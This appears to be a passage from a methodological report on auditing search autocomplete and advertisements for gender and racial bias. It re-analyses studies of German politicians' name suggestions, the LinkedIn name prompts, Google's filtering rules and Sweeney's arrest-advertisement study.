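| Suggestions | top ten, single words | top ten, some phrases shortened to one word | eight levels deep, phrases included |
| Weight for rank | no | yes | no |
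| Women's personal suggestions | 2.4 points more (*p* = 0.025) | no clear difference (*p* = 0.38) | no clear difference (*p* = 0.70) |
| Women's political suggestions | no clear difference (*p* = 0.37) | fewer and lower (*p* < 0.01) | more (*p* = 0.045) |
| Women's place names | not tested | no clear difference (*p* = 0.19) | fewer (*p* = 0.022) |

No two studies found the same group difference in the same direction. The 2022 paper says that both earlier studies found fewer political suggestions for women, but the 2019 study found no such difference. Its model of political suggestions explained none of the variation.

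The 2021 result is the strongest of the three. Men's political scores averaged 0.70 and women's 0.49, and the gap was still 0.20 after Haak and Schaer controlled for age, party and state, so those attributes explain almost none of it. The model predicts a gap of about the same size between two politicians of the same sex who are 30 years apart in age, with the older one scoring higher.

Women's scores were thus 30% lower, but the difference of 0.21 is small on a scale that runs to 4.54. A single political suggestion that was always in tenth place would add more than that to a score. The models explained 7% of the variation for personal suggestions, 1% for place names and 5% for political suggestions.

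The 2022 result is much weaker. Haak and Schaer tested women against men on three topics, and anyone who runs several tests has several chances of a fluke. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 3 = 0.017

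The differences in political suggestions (p = 0.045) and place names (p = 0.022) are not significant after correction for three tests. That correction is lenient, because the study also tested age, party and political office.

The 2021 gap in political suggestions remains significant after the same correction. The 2019 gap in personal suggestions is borderline because its p-value of 0.025 equals the threshold for two topics but is too high for three. That study's two models contained 42 coefficients for sex, age, party and state. Six had p-values below 0.05, whereas about two would be expected by chance.

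### Why the studies disagree

Haak and Schaer may be right that the rarer suggestions deep in the tree differ from the top ten. They had the data to test this by comparing each name's top ten suggestions with the rest, but they report no such comparison.

The other difference Haak and Schaer mention is phrases. Rerunning the test on the 2022 data without the phrases would show whether they matter. The studies also differ in several important ways besides depth and phrases, the only two differences Haak and Schaer treat as important.

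Rank weighting is one possible reason for studies to disagree, since it can turn a lead into a deficit, as the example with Keller and Roth showed. If women had more political suggestions but men had theirs nearer the top, a weighted study and an unweighted one would disagree without either being wrong. This explanation doesn't fit the 2021 data very well, since women's political suggestions in that data were fewer and also ranked lower.

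The small sample is a more plausible explanation, but only partly. Even if sex alone accounted for the whole 5% that the 2021 political model explained, a test with 54 names would detect a gap of that size only about one time in three. But it would find a significant gap in the opposite direction less than one time in a hundred. Sampling chance could therefore easily have hidden the 2021 gap, but is unlikely to have reversed it unless something else had also changed.

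Who held office had changed by the 2022 test for sex, which didn't control for anything else. In a separate comparison, current ministers had more political suggestions than other politicians (*p* = 0.015). Eight of the 16 ministers in the cabinet that took office in December 2021 were women, while women made up only about a third of the other people on the list. Women may therefore have had more political suggestions partly because a larger share of them had just become ministers. A regression that included both sex and office would help to settle this.

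The place names raise another possibility. A politician's shares of political, personal and place suggestions add up to 100%, so if women have fewer place names, they must have more of something else. Imagine these averages:

| | Political | Personal | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Men | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The share of political suggestions is 6 percentage points higher for women than for men, but if the auditor leaves out the places, politics makes up half of the remaining suggestions for both sexes. The real place group included "architect bochum" and "prof. leipzig anatomy", which are probably not about leading politicians but about other people with the same names, whom users tell apart by adding a city. If the men on the list had more namesakes than the women, as the two Gerd Müllers suggest might happen, the men's shares of political suggestions would be lower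 for a reason unrelated to how people see female politicians.

### A gap that depends on the party

The three regressions each estimate a single gap between women and men across all parties. If women in one party had more personal suggestions than their male colleagues and women in another had fewer, these differences could cancel out.

Pradel allowed the gap to vary. The thesis covers 703 members of the German parliament and Google's daily suggestions for them from election night in September 2017 to March 2019, scored with the word lists described above. Overall, women and men did not differ measurably in the balance of personal and role words. Within parties, the picture was different:

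| Party | Women's score minus men's |
|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | −2.77 |
| CDU/CSU (centre right) | −0.75 |
| SPD (centre left) | +0.28 |

These figures account for age and for each politician's place on the party list. Suggestions for right-wing women were less personal than those for their male colleagues, the opposite of what a stereotype about women and family would predict. Pradel argues that voters doubt whether right-wing women are competent and tough enough, and so look up their positions and careers. That doubt would still reflect a stereotype, but one that makes the suggestions more political.

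The word lists are unlikely to be the cause, because when Pradel applied them to the same politicians' Wikipedia articles, the articles on right-wing women scored as more personal than those on right-wing men. A politician's popularity, measured by visits to their Wikipedia page, also made no difference.

If the logarithms are natural, the AfD figure means that the ratio of personal to role words was about one-sixteenth as high for the party's women as for its men. But the AfD had only about ten women in that parliament, so a few unusual lists could account for much of the difference.

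Pradel describes SPD women as having significantly more personal suggestions than SPD men, but the significant number, 1.03, is the difference between the SPD's gender gap and the CDU/CSU's. Subtracting 0.75 gives a gap of 0.28 within the SPD, and Pradel gives no separate test of whether that gap differs from zero.

If the gap does vary by party, the mix of parties in a sample will affect the result. The AfD was not in the parliament whose members Bonart and colleagues studied, but the 2021 study included it. Timing might also matter. Pradel compared suggestions for 937 politicians in the three months before the 2017 election with those in the three months after it. Right-wing women seemed to get more personal suggestions than right-wing men before the vote, and fewer afterwards. Pradel calls this evidence tentative, and found no significant change in the gap for women in general. Still,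 Bonart and colleagues collected all their suggestions in the months before that election, and theirs is the only TH Köln study in which women had more personal suggestions than men.

### Fame and hostile suggestions

The newest study of politicians' names covers hostile or slanted suggestions instead of topics. Haak presented it at a conference in September 2025, and the media researcher Axel Bruns summarized it in Bruns (2025), *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions*. The study collected about 47,000 different suggestions by entering the names of 352 US politicians into Google and Bing, alone and followed by each letter of the alphabet. Language models then labelled the suggestions and compared them in pairs for bias. Changing the model altered the results slightly but not the overall patterns.

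On Google, famous and popular politicians, Republicans, and younger politicians attracted more biased suggestions. Google had somewhat more of them than Bing, but Bing's were worse on average. On both engines, biased suggestions tended to appear further down the list, so a score weighted by rank would make them seem less important than a simple count would.

TH Köln's list of Haak's publications, whose latest entries are from 2024, includes no full paper on the project. The summary gives no effect sizes or p-values and doesn't mention sex among the results. Sex could be missing because the results for women and men did not differ, or because the talk was short.

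It also doesn't specify whether "more" means a larger number or a larger share of biased suggestions. A famous name brings up far more suggestions of every kind than a little-known one, so if one in 20 suggestions is biased for everyone, a famous politician will have many more biased suggestions without being treated differently. Only a larger share would show that fame changes the mix of suggestions.

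People who are often in the news may be more likely to get derogatory search suggestions. Hazen and colleagues plotted Google searches for the Democratic politician Maxine Waters and the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson between March 2018 and September 2019. When either received unflattering news coverage, derogatory searches rose sharply and often overtook neutral ones. An engine that ranks suggestions by recent searches could then replace a neutral suggestion with an insult. People who are rarely in the news have fewer of these spikes.

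This is another reason to match names on fame. If the men in a sample were better known than the women, their fame could attract more hostile suggestions, which would hide a real bias against women. Bruns also reports that ethnicity had different effects on Google and Bing. Without figures for how famous the politicians in each ethnic group were or what each engine's users were searching for, we cannot tell whether the engines treated the names differently or their users did.

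## Comparing suggestions with real search demand

To separate a search engine's influence on suggestions from that of its users, an auditor needs a popularity benchmark, an outside estimate of how often people search for a name with a given completion. If 3% of the people who look up Anna Keller ask about her husband, and the same share of those who look up Stefan Roth ask about his wife, search demand doesn't explain why only Keller's suggestions mention a spouse.

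Google says on its help page that people shouldn't compare Autocomplete with Google Trends, its public tool for measuring interest in searches, because Autocomplete doesn't simply display the most common queries. For that reason, not every mismatch should be treated as bias. But an auditor who wants to know how far suggestions depart from demand needs some measure of demand, and Trends is the obvious one.

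### Google Trends

Google Trends uses a sample of real searches. Google divides the searches for a term by all the searches in the same place and period, then scales the results so that the highest is 100. A term that scores 50 had half the share of searches of a term that scores 100, but the auditor can't tell whether people searched for it 50 times or 50,000 times.

Trends also rounds its scores to whole numbers, so a query can score 0 when compared with a much more popular one. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) compares five Bavarian towns. People searched for Munich so much more than for the small town of Arnstorf that Arnstorf scored 0 throughout 2019. A backbencher's name could easily score 0 for the same reason when compared with a chancellor's.

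Suppose people search for a politician's name 10,000 times in a month, including 100 times with "arrest". If the auditor enters both queries together, the name scores 100 and the name with "arrest" scores 1. But that 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 before rounding, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. West's solution is to link the two queries through others of intermediate popularity.

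Now suppose that 1,000 of the searches include "age". Next to the name, "age" scores 10. In a separate request, with "age" at 100, "arrest" also scores 10. The auditor multiplies the two ratios:

arrest / name = (arrest / age) × (age / name) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Each 10 was between 9.5 and 10.5 before rounding, so the share is between 0.9% and 1.1%.

West's free software keeps a list of such linking queries, ordered by popularity, and finds the right one to compare with a new query. This took two requests on average for the Bavarian towns. On this scale, Munich was about 2% as popular as the query "facebook", and Arnstorf about 0.003%. Google (2025) has since announced a version of Trends that programs can query, with five years of data. It puts separate requests on the same scale, so auditors wouldn't need linking queries, but Google launched it as an early test for a limited number of applicants.

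Neither tool helps with very rare names. Google shows a 0 for any term that few people search for. It also adds random noise to protect privacy, and the noise is most noticeable for rare terms, so a sudden rise in "lena albers arrest" might not reflect any searches. If the women in a sample are less famous than the men, more of their completions will score 0, and an auditor who takes 0 to mean no searches will wrongly conclude that the engine made up the women's suggestions.

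Spelling can have a similar effect. Trends leaves out queries with apostrophes and other special characters, so it may miss many searches for people called O'Brien or D'Andre but hardly any for people called Baker.

Google Trends can also measure interest in a topic instead of typed words. A topic combines searches in different spellings and languages, and should separate the politician Gerd Müller from the footballer. Topics are therefore useful for matching people on fame. They can't show how often users add "husband" to a name, because they count all searches about the person together.

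### Keyword Planner and volunteer panels

Google's Keyword Planner, a tool for advertisers, estimates the number of searches per month, which Trends does not. Google's *About Keyword Planner forecasts* explains that this figure is normally a 12-month average, that it is rounded, and that it includes a query's "close variants". Including variants helps when someone misspells a name, but it would be unhelpful if it combined searches for Stefan Roth with searches for a different person called Stephan Roth.

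The rounding is coarse even for paying advertisers. SISTRIX, a company that sells search data, found that they get figures in fixed steps such as 12,100, 14,800 and 18,100. Each step is about 22% above the one before, more than the 20% margin for matching Keller with Roth. Advertisers who spend little may see only broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000, according to a notice from Google quoted in the forum thread *New limits to AdWords search volume data oh my*. In that band, someone with 1,100 searches a month would look as popular as Keller, who has 9,000.

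Combining Trends with Keyword Planner works better than using either alone. *Estimating the Total Volume of Queries to a Search Engine* (2021) describes measuring every query in Trends relative to one fixed query, then estimating a factor to convert the relative figures into numbers of searches. If Keyword Planner gives "anna keller age" about 1,000 searches a month, and Trends shows a tenth as much interest in "anna keller arrest", the second query has roughly 100 searches a month.

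A panel of volunteers could install a browser extension that records what they type, which suggestions they see and whether they pick one. Neither tool provides this data. The extension could also hide suggestions from a random half of the panel, whose searches would then approximate unprompted demand.

A volunteer panel would be too small to check any one person's list. If a country has 60 million people who use search engines, a panel of 10,000 would make only one or two of the 9,000 monthly searches for Keller, and about 33 of the 200,000 for a finance minister. The auditor could pool the searches for a hundred women like Keller and collect about 1,800 in a year, enough to compare women with men. Volunteers also know that the software is recording them, and may avoid the embarrassing searches that matter most to the audit.

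### Searches that began as suggestions

Google Trends and Keyword Planner don't offer a way to separate searches people typed in full from suggestions they picked. The difference between total searches and fully typed ones could be large. In 2018 Google said that Autocomplete reduced typing by about 25%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete*. A benchmark made from these tools therefore includes some demand that the suggestions created.

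An auditor can estimate how much this matters by reversing the earlier formula for logged searches. If a share *s* of users take the top suggestion whatever they had in mind, and *L* is a completion's share of the log, true demand is:

(*L* − *s*) / (1 − *s*) for the top suggestion

*L* / (1 − *s*) for any other

In the earlier example, "divorce" made up 54.5% of logged searches for Keller, where it was the top suggestion, and 24.5% for her colleague Lena Albers, where it wasn't. The real difference in demand depends heavily on *s*:

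| Share who take the top suggestion regardless | Demand for "divorce", Keller | Demand for "divorce", Albers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 30 points |
| 17% | 45% | 30% | 16 points |
| 30% | 35% | 35% | none |

Nobody outside Google knows which row applies to a politician's name, so the auditor should report the range. The auditor can also check searches in the opposite order, such as "divorce anna keller", as was done for Bettina Wulff.

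### Two names and a threshold

Even a perfect count of searches can mislead an auditor who ignores how many people look up each name. Suppose a search engine suggests "arrest" after a name only if people have searched for that combination at least 50 times:

| | Searches for the name | Share with "arrest" | Searches with "arrest" | Suggested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | yes |
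| Name B | 500 | 4% | 20 | no |

Only A gets the suggestion, although people who look up B are four times as likely to ask about an arrest. An auditor comparing the lists would think A was the one with the problem. If A's group is mostly famous people and B's is mostly little-known ones, the threshold could hide a strong association between B's group and crime.

If B became better known and got 1,250 searches, the same 4% would reach the threshold of 50, and "arrest" would appear even though the people searching were no more suspicious than before. If the engine instead required 2% of a name's searches, the original result would reverse, and only B would get the suggestion.

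Trends could make the same example even more misleading. If the auditor entered all four queries together, A's name would score 100, A with "arrest" 1, B's name 5, and B with "arrest" 0, because Trends would round 0.2 down. There would appear to be no demand for B with "arrest". Comparing each completion with the name alone, in a separate request for each person, would give the correct 1% and 4%, provided that 20 searches were enough for Trends to show a result.

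Small counts can also differ by chance. For 20 searches out of 500, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.6% to 6.1%, still well above A's 1%. That calculation assumes the searches are independent. If one landlord made ten of them, the real difference would be much smaller.

### When popularity is the prejudice

Suppose instead that A and B are equally famous and neither has ever been arrested, but A's name sounds white and B's sounds Black. People still search for "arrest" four times as often with B's name as with A's, and the engine suggests it in the same proportion. An auditor who controls for the number of these searches will find no gap between the two names.

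The arithmetic would be right, but if people ask about B's arrest because of a stereotype, the auditor has removed the thing that the audit set out to measure. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. It happens when someone controls for a step between a cause and its effect:

race people infer from the name → searches for "arrest" → suggestion of "arrest"

Controlling for search popularity isolates what the engine adds, which helps show whether the algorithm makes users' prejudice worse. If popularity explains a gap in suggestions, the algorithm isn't adding bias. The outcome still isn't necessarily fair, because an employer who types B's name sees "arrest" either way.

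Controlling for how often people search for the name alone is less risky, because it compares people of similar fame without removing differences in what users ask about them. It can still go wrong if newspapers mostly ignore Black councillors until someone accuses one of a crime, because the same coverage then makes the councillor famous and attaches the accusation to the name.

Adjusting for logged searches can hide discrimination by the algorithm, because the engine's own suggestions led to some of the searches that add "divorce" to Keller's name.

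It is better to report the gap in suggestions, the gap in searches, and the difference between them. If family completions are 12 percentage points more common in suggestions for women than for men, and 8 points more common in searches, the engine adds about 4 points, or more if its suggestions prompted some of the searches. The 8-point gap in searches still needs an explanation, which could be prejudice or news coverage of several ministers' husbands that month.

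### Stephanie and Stephen on LinkedIn

In 2016 LinkedIn defended its name suggestions by pointing to popularity, and public records offer a partial test of that explanation. Day (2016) reported in The Seattle Times article *How LinkedIn's search engine may reflect a gender bias* that a search for "Stephanie Williams" brought up a prompt asking whether the user meant "Stephen Williams". About 2,500 profiles included the name Stephanie Williams, so the user had probably not misspelled it.

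LinkedIn also suggested changing Andrea to Andrew, Danielle to Daniel, Michaela to Michael and Alexa to Alex. At least a dozen of the most common women's names in the US brought up a man's name, while none of the 100 most common men's names brought up a woman's.

LinkedIn said the prompts reflected how people used the site, and that it didn't ask users their gender. A spokeswoman said the algorithm followed the "relative frequencies of words appearing in past queries and member profiles" and had nothing to do with gender, according to the BBC's *LinkedIn denies gender bias claim over site search*.

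If that was the whole explanation, the prompts should have led from rarer names to more common ones with similar spellings, regardless of sex. LinkedIn's frequencies aren't public, but American birth records are. The table adds the counts in the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1970s* and Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1980s*, which cover people who were about 26 to 46 years old in 2016:

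| Woman's name | Births | Man's name | Births | More common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea | 184,688 | Andrew | 418,037 | Andrew, 2.3 times |
| Danielle | 195,299 | Daniel | 590,022 | Daniel, 3.0 times |
| Stephanie | 378,641 | Stephen | 221,447 | Stephanie, 1.7 times |
| Jessica | 613,016 | Jesse | 130,807 | Jessica, 4.7 times |
| Christina | 271,761 | Christian | 55,194 | Christina, 4.9 times |

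Andrea, Danielle, Michaela and Alexa all fit LinkedIn's explanation. Michaela and Alexa didn't make the top 200 in either decade, while Michael was the most common boy's name in both.

Popularity does not explain the best-known example, Stephanie and Stephen, well. Stephanie was the more common name, and still is when the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1960s* is included, by about 471,000 to 374,000. Stephen leads only over a much longer period, 1925 to 2024, by 836,135 to 740,151 in the agency's *Top Names Over the Last 100 Years*.

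But LinkedIn was counting its own members and searches, not American births. Quartz's *LinkedIn’s search algorithm apparently favored men until this week* reports 7,200 results for Stephen Williams, nearly three times as many as for Stephanie Williams. That supports the company's position, although the difference is odd. A shortage of female members in the US can't account for it, since Day cites a Pew survey in which 26% of American men who used the internet were on LinkedIn, compared with 25% of women. Members from other countries might explain it, because the birth records cover only people born in the US, or the search might have counted some Stevens as Stephens.

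Jesse is harder for LinkedIn to explain. Turning Jesse into Jessica takes three changes of letters, as many as turning Stephen into Stephanie, and Jessica is far more common. A rule based on frequency should arguably have asked people searching for Jesse whether they meant Jessica. Jesse is among the 100 most common men's names of the past century, but Day found no such prompts for the 100 names in the newspaper's test. (Christian is a less fair test, because the word also appears in profiles as a religion.)

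Perhaps Day used a list without Jesse, or LinkedIn's algorithm required a closer match for short names. Or perhaps users searched for men so much more often than women that Jesse appeared in the query log more often than Jessica. In that case, search frequencies would explain the prompts and also contain a gender gap.

The rule could also affect women more without using information about anyone's sex, which is what this report earlier called unequal effect without different treatment. Many women's names are men's names with a different ending, and the man's name is often more common. A rule that steers people towards the more common name will therefore suggest Daniel to people searching for Danielle more often than the reverse.

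On 7 September 2016, LinkedIn changed its search algorithm to recognise people's names and stop suggesting male or female alternatives. Quartz then searched for Dana, Joan, Danielle, Alexa and Stephanie, and LinkedIn suggested no other names.

### What Google removes from people's names

Google goes further than LinkedIn by removing particular completions. Its current rules forbid predictions that "associate potentially disparaging or sensitive terms with named individuals". These include predictions involving harassment, threats, inappropriate sexualisation, or private information that could expose someone to harassment or fraud. Google also forbids accusations of serious wrongdoing without well-established evidence, and predictions that could be read as a position for or against a politician.

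Automated systems block most of these predictions, and employees remove others along with close variations, but some still appear. In February 2022, Haak and Schaer found that Annalena Baerbock's name could lead to the suggestion "address private potsdam", which the current rule on private information seems to forbid.

Google allows exceptions for completions that help people understand current events and politics. "Arrest" might therefore appear in the suggestions for a senator but not for a private person, even if people searched for it equally often with both names. An auditor who compared famous and obscure people could then wrongly conclude that fame changes what users search for.

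The rules also change over time. In 2018 Google announced that it would remove more hateful and violent predictions, including those prejudiced against an individual for reasons other than race, religion or membership of another group. It kept some offensive song and book titles if the suggestion included a word such as "lyrics" or "book". Haak and Schaer collected suggestions for politicians' names for 34 months, starting in 2017, so their data includes lists from before and after the change.

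### Accusations of political favouritism

In June 2016 the YouTube channel SourceFed accused Google of protecting Hillary Clinton, soon to be the Democratic candidate for president. When someone typed "hillary clinton cri", Google suggested phrases such as "crime reform", while Bing and Yahoo suggested "criminal charges". Google replied that Autocomplete did not favour any candidate and did not show offensive or disparaging completions with a person's name.

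Epstein later made a similar accusation, but his comparison with Bing and Yahoo had the same weakness, since different engines have different users. A better test would have checked whether Google suggested equally popular accusations against Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders. Those should have appeared if Google was protecting Clinton, and been missing if it was applying a general rule.

A general rule against suggesting accusations could still have helped Clinton more than her rivals. The FBI was investigating her use of a private email server, so many people had reason to search for her name with "indictment". Such a rule makes the most difference to the candidate whose name people most often search with accusations. This unequal effect would not be evidence that Google wanted her to win.

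Google explained a similar dispute in more detail in 2024. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July, Autocomplete did not suggest searches about the attempt. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, asked why. Isakowitz (2024), Google's vice president for government affairs, replied that a filter blocked predictions about hypothetical violence against current political figures. The filter did not cover historical figures such as President Truman, whom Marshall had also mentioned. It was still in place after the shooting, when the violence was no longer hypothetical.

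Other people had complained that "president donald" produced no relevant suggestions. Isakowitz blamed a separate bug that affected former presidents of both parties, including Barack Obama, and said that "vice president k" had produced nothing either. Kamala Harris was then vice president and running against Trump.

The blanks for Obama and Harris count against the theory that Google was hiding only Trump. The letter includes a screenshot for Obama, but no figures for how many names the bug affected or how long it lasted. An auditor who had saved the suggestions for politicians of both parties every day could have checked. By the time Google replied, it had begun changing the filter and had updated the predictions for presidents, so a new test could not reproduce the old lists.

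### How a filter can hide a gap or create one

If users search for "arrest" four times as often with Black-sounding names as with other names, and Google removes the word from the suggestions for every name, the lists will look equal. The filter does some good, because employers no longer see the word. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude that users don't associate Black-sounding names with arrest, and the association could reappear in the suggestions through a word the filter missed, such as "mugshot".

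A filter can also create a difference in an unrelated topic. Suppose that users search for politics equally often with Keller's name and Roth's, but also make sexual searches about Keller:

| | Political | Family | Sexual | Political share before filter | Political share after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | 57% |
| Roth | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

After Google removes the three sexual suggestions, Keller's list looks more political than Roth's, although it contains the same number of political suggestions. If Google fills the empty places, the result depends on what comes next in her log. A study could report that an engine presents women as more political when it had only removed sexual suggestions about them.

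Names themselves may also trigger filters. A woman called Isis could lose ordinary suggestions because a terrorist group has the same name. If this happened more often with Arabic names than with German ones, the suggestions would differ even if users searched for the same things about everybody.

### Telling a removal from a lack of interest

A blank is a completion, or a whole list, that is missing although search demand suggests it should appear. To look for one, an auditor can type the name followed by more and more of the missing word: "anna keller a", "anna keller arr", "anna keller arres". After "a", "arrest" may be missing because "age" and "address" are more popular, but almost no other completions match "arres". If "arrest" still doesn't appear, even though Trends shows many searches for it, Google has probably removed it.

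Auditors can also follow suggestions several levels deep, as Haak and Schaer did to find almost everything a user could see. If a completion is missing from the top ten but appears at a deeper level, it was ranked low rather than removed everywhere. Besides trying synonyms, the auditor should enter the same word after other names with similar search demand. If "arrest" is missing for all of them, a general rule is probably the reason.

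It helps to repeat each request on several days and include a name that always produces suggestions. If that name also returns none, the connection has probably failed or Google has blocked the program.

Other search engines provide weaker evidence. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) collected stereotypes by letting search engines complete questions about social groups. Google returned no completions for groups that are frequent targets of hate, so the study also used Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Most of the offensive completions came from Yahoo. If a completion appears on Yahoo but not on Google, Google may have removed it, or Yahoo's users may search for different things.

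In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) examined the same three engines. They found that, overall, the engines heavily filtered stereotypes about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnic groups, but filtered those about age and gender much less. Google and DuckDuckGo removed a lot, while Yahoo removed little. If filters for names follow the same pattern, more insults could remain in suggestions for women's names than in those for Muslim names.

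Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, found that Google filtered suggestions more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. Differences between English suggestions for British politicians and Serbian suggestions for Serbian politicians could therefore reflect filtering more than searchers' attitudes.

A lack of suggestions can also mean that nobody searches for the topic. In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) entered "Why are [group] so" for 146 social groups in November 2023, in English on Google and in Chinese on Baidu, China's best-known search engine. Google returned no suggestions for all seven groups defined by sexual orientation, about half of the 47 nationalities, and most of the 30 ethnic and regional groups. Baidu returned suggestions for every nationality, but none for hipsters or boomers.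 Liu and colleagues think that Google was avoiding stereotypes, and that Baidu had no suggestions for hipsters and boomers because people in China weren't familiar with them.

Liu and colleagues also found that 53% of Google's suggestions changed the question or the group. For example, "Why are schoolgirls so" could turn into a question about why teenagers are depressed. They couldn't tell how much of this came from filters and how much from users' searches. An auditor of names should watch for the same problem, such as a list for Lena Albers that contains only suggestions about another Albers. A program that only counts suggestions would record a full list, even though none of them were about her.

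YouTube, which Google owns, has similar gaps. Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, entered 84 phrases for each of four racial groups in the summer of 2023. YouTube suggested several forms of the slogan "white lives matter", but nothing comparable for "black lives matter". It also suggested questions about personal hygiene for Black people only, such as how often a Black man should wash his hair. YouTube may have filtered one slogan but not the other, and the hair questions may have come from Black users looking for advice on textured hair. Ha and colleagues had no search counts, and they say it is unclear how users' searches influence the suggestions.

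An auditor who can't tell why a suggestion is missing can calculate the gap between women's and men's family suggestions twice, first treating the missing suggestion as truly absent and then restoring it at the rank its search count would give it. If women have more family suggestions in both calculations, the filter is not the reason. If the gap appears in only one, the auditor needs Google's removal records to explain it.

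## Arrest-record advertisements beside Black and white names

Auditors cannot see how often a search suggestion appears or how often people choose it, but advertisers can see much of the equivalent data for their advertisements. Anyone who pays Google to show an advertisement beside searches for a name can look up how many times the advertisement appeared (its impressions), how many people clicked on it, roughly how many people search for the name, and whether Google will still show the advertisement. Advertisements are therefore the best available test of how a search engine learns about names.

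### Searching for 2,184 names

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), the best-known study of these advertisements, began when Adam Tanner, a colleague of the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, typed her name into a search engine to find one of her papers. He saw an advertisement that read "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" Sweeney paid the company behind it, Instant Checkmate, to see its records, and it had no arrest record for anyone with her name. Tanner then searched for his own name, which sounds white, and the same company's advertisement offered background information without mentioning arrest.

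To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney took 62 first names, half given mainly to Black babies and half mainly to white babies. Nearly all came from two earlier studies of birth records in Massachusetts and California. She then looked for real people with these first names by searching for combinations such as "Ebony PhD" or by using PeekYou, a website that compiles profiles of people active online. This gave her 2,184 full names.

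Sweeney assigned race by first name alone, then checked the method against photographs. Among people whose race she could judge from a photograph, 88% of those with Black-identified first names looked Black, and 96% of those with white-identified names looked white. The method worked badly for a few names, such as Jamal. Only 10 of 21 people with that name looked Black, far fewer than Gaddis's birth data would suggest. These mismatches matter less because the advertisement appears beside the name, whoever it belongs to.

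In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for each name once on Google and once on the news website Reuters.com, where Google supplied the advertisements. She cleared the browser's cookies before each search. Most of the 5,337 advertisements she collected offered public records, such as addresses and criminal histories. Several companies sold criminal histories, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest" in its advertisements.

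| | Black-identified names | White-identified names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate advertisements on Reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, suggesting an arrest | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Instant Checkmate advertisements on Google | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

A chi-squared test compares such counts with what one would expect if the wording had nothing to do with the name. Of all 1,126 Instant Checkmate advertisements on Reuters.com, 599 (53.2%) mentioned arrest. At that rate, 260 of the 488 beside Black-identified names would have done so, but 291 did. The test makes the same comparison for all four combinations of name and wording and adds up the results:

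χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 14.32

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 1,000 studies. The value for Google was 7.71, and chance would produce one at least that large less than once in 100 studies.

Sweeney also calculated the adverse-impact ratio, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to look for discrimination in hiring. The ratio is the success rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful one, and a result below 80% suggests possible discrimination. She counted a neutral advertisement as a success and got 40% / 52% = 77% for Reuters.com and 8% / 20% = 40% for Google.

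The gap between Black and white names was 12 percentage points on both websites, but Google looks far worse by the ratio because neutral advertisements were rare there for everybody. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Using the rates of arrest advertisements, it is 81% for Reuters.com and 88% for Google, and both would pass. Like Sweeney, regulators normally compare rates of the good outcome, here a neutral advertisement, but an auditor should report the percentages as well as the ratio.

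### Does the gap hold up?

The chi-squared test treats all 1,126 advertisements as independent, but those for people with the same first name tended to be similar. Among white-identified names on Reuters.com, 81% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for people called Dustin mentioned arrest, compared with 23% for Jill. Among Black-identified names, the share was 86% for DeShawn and 25% for Imani.

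A few examples can therefore mislead. The BBC's *Google searches expose racial bias, says study of names* reported that searches for Leroy, Kareem and Keisha brought up advertisements with the word "Arrested?", while searches for Brad, Luke and Katie did not. But in Sweeney's Reuters.com data, 70% of the advertisements for Brad mentioned arrest, compared with 33% for Kareem.

Sweeney's tables allow a fairer test that counts each first name once. The average share of arrest advertisements is 59% across the 31 Black-identified first names and 47% across the 31 white-identified ones. A t-test on those 62 shares gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the gap is very unlikely to come from a few odd names.

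The disparity is less certain for the half of the sample drawn from PeekYou. In that half, 57% of the advertisements for Black-identified names mentioned arrest, against 51% for white-identified names, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.14). Among the professionals whom Sweeney found by searching for degrees, the figures were 63% and 47%.

Google showed 44 Instant Checkmate advertisements per 100 Black-identified names and only 5 per 100 white-identified names, a much bigger gap than the one in wording. But Sweeney searched for 812 of the names with a program and for the rest by hand. The 15 white-identified first names that came only from the California study account for exactly 812 full names, so the program probably searched for white-identified names only. Those 812 names brought up just three Instant Checkmate advertisements on Google. If Google showed fewer advertisements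 to programs, some of the gap came from the way she searched.

Leaving out those 812 names raises the figure for white names from 5 to 12 per 100, still far below 44. On Reuters.com, it slightly widens the gap in wording, to 60% against 45%. The main finding still holds, but these changes are a good reason to search for both groups of names in the same way.

### Who chose the wording?

The advertisements did not match arrest records. Instant Checkmate had arrest records for people called Kristen Sparrow and Kristen Lindquist, but its advertisements did not appear when Sweeney searched for them. A search for Latanya Farrell brought up an arrest advertisement, although the company had no arrest record for her.

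Google told the BBC that it "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose which searches to target. Instant Checkmate said it had "absolutely no technology in place to even connect a name with a race", according to a HuffPost report in the AI Incident Database. The company had also told Sweeney that it gave Google the same ad texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first names.

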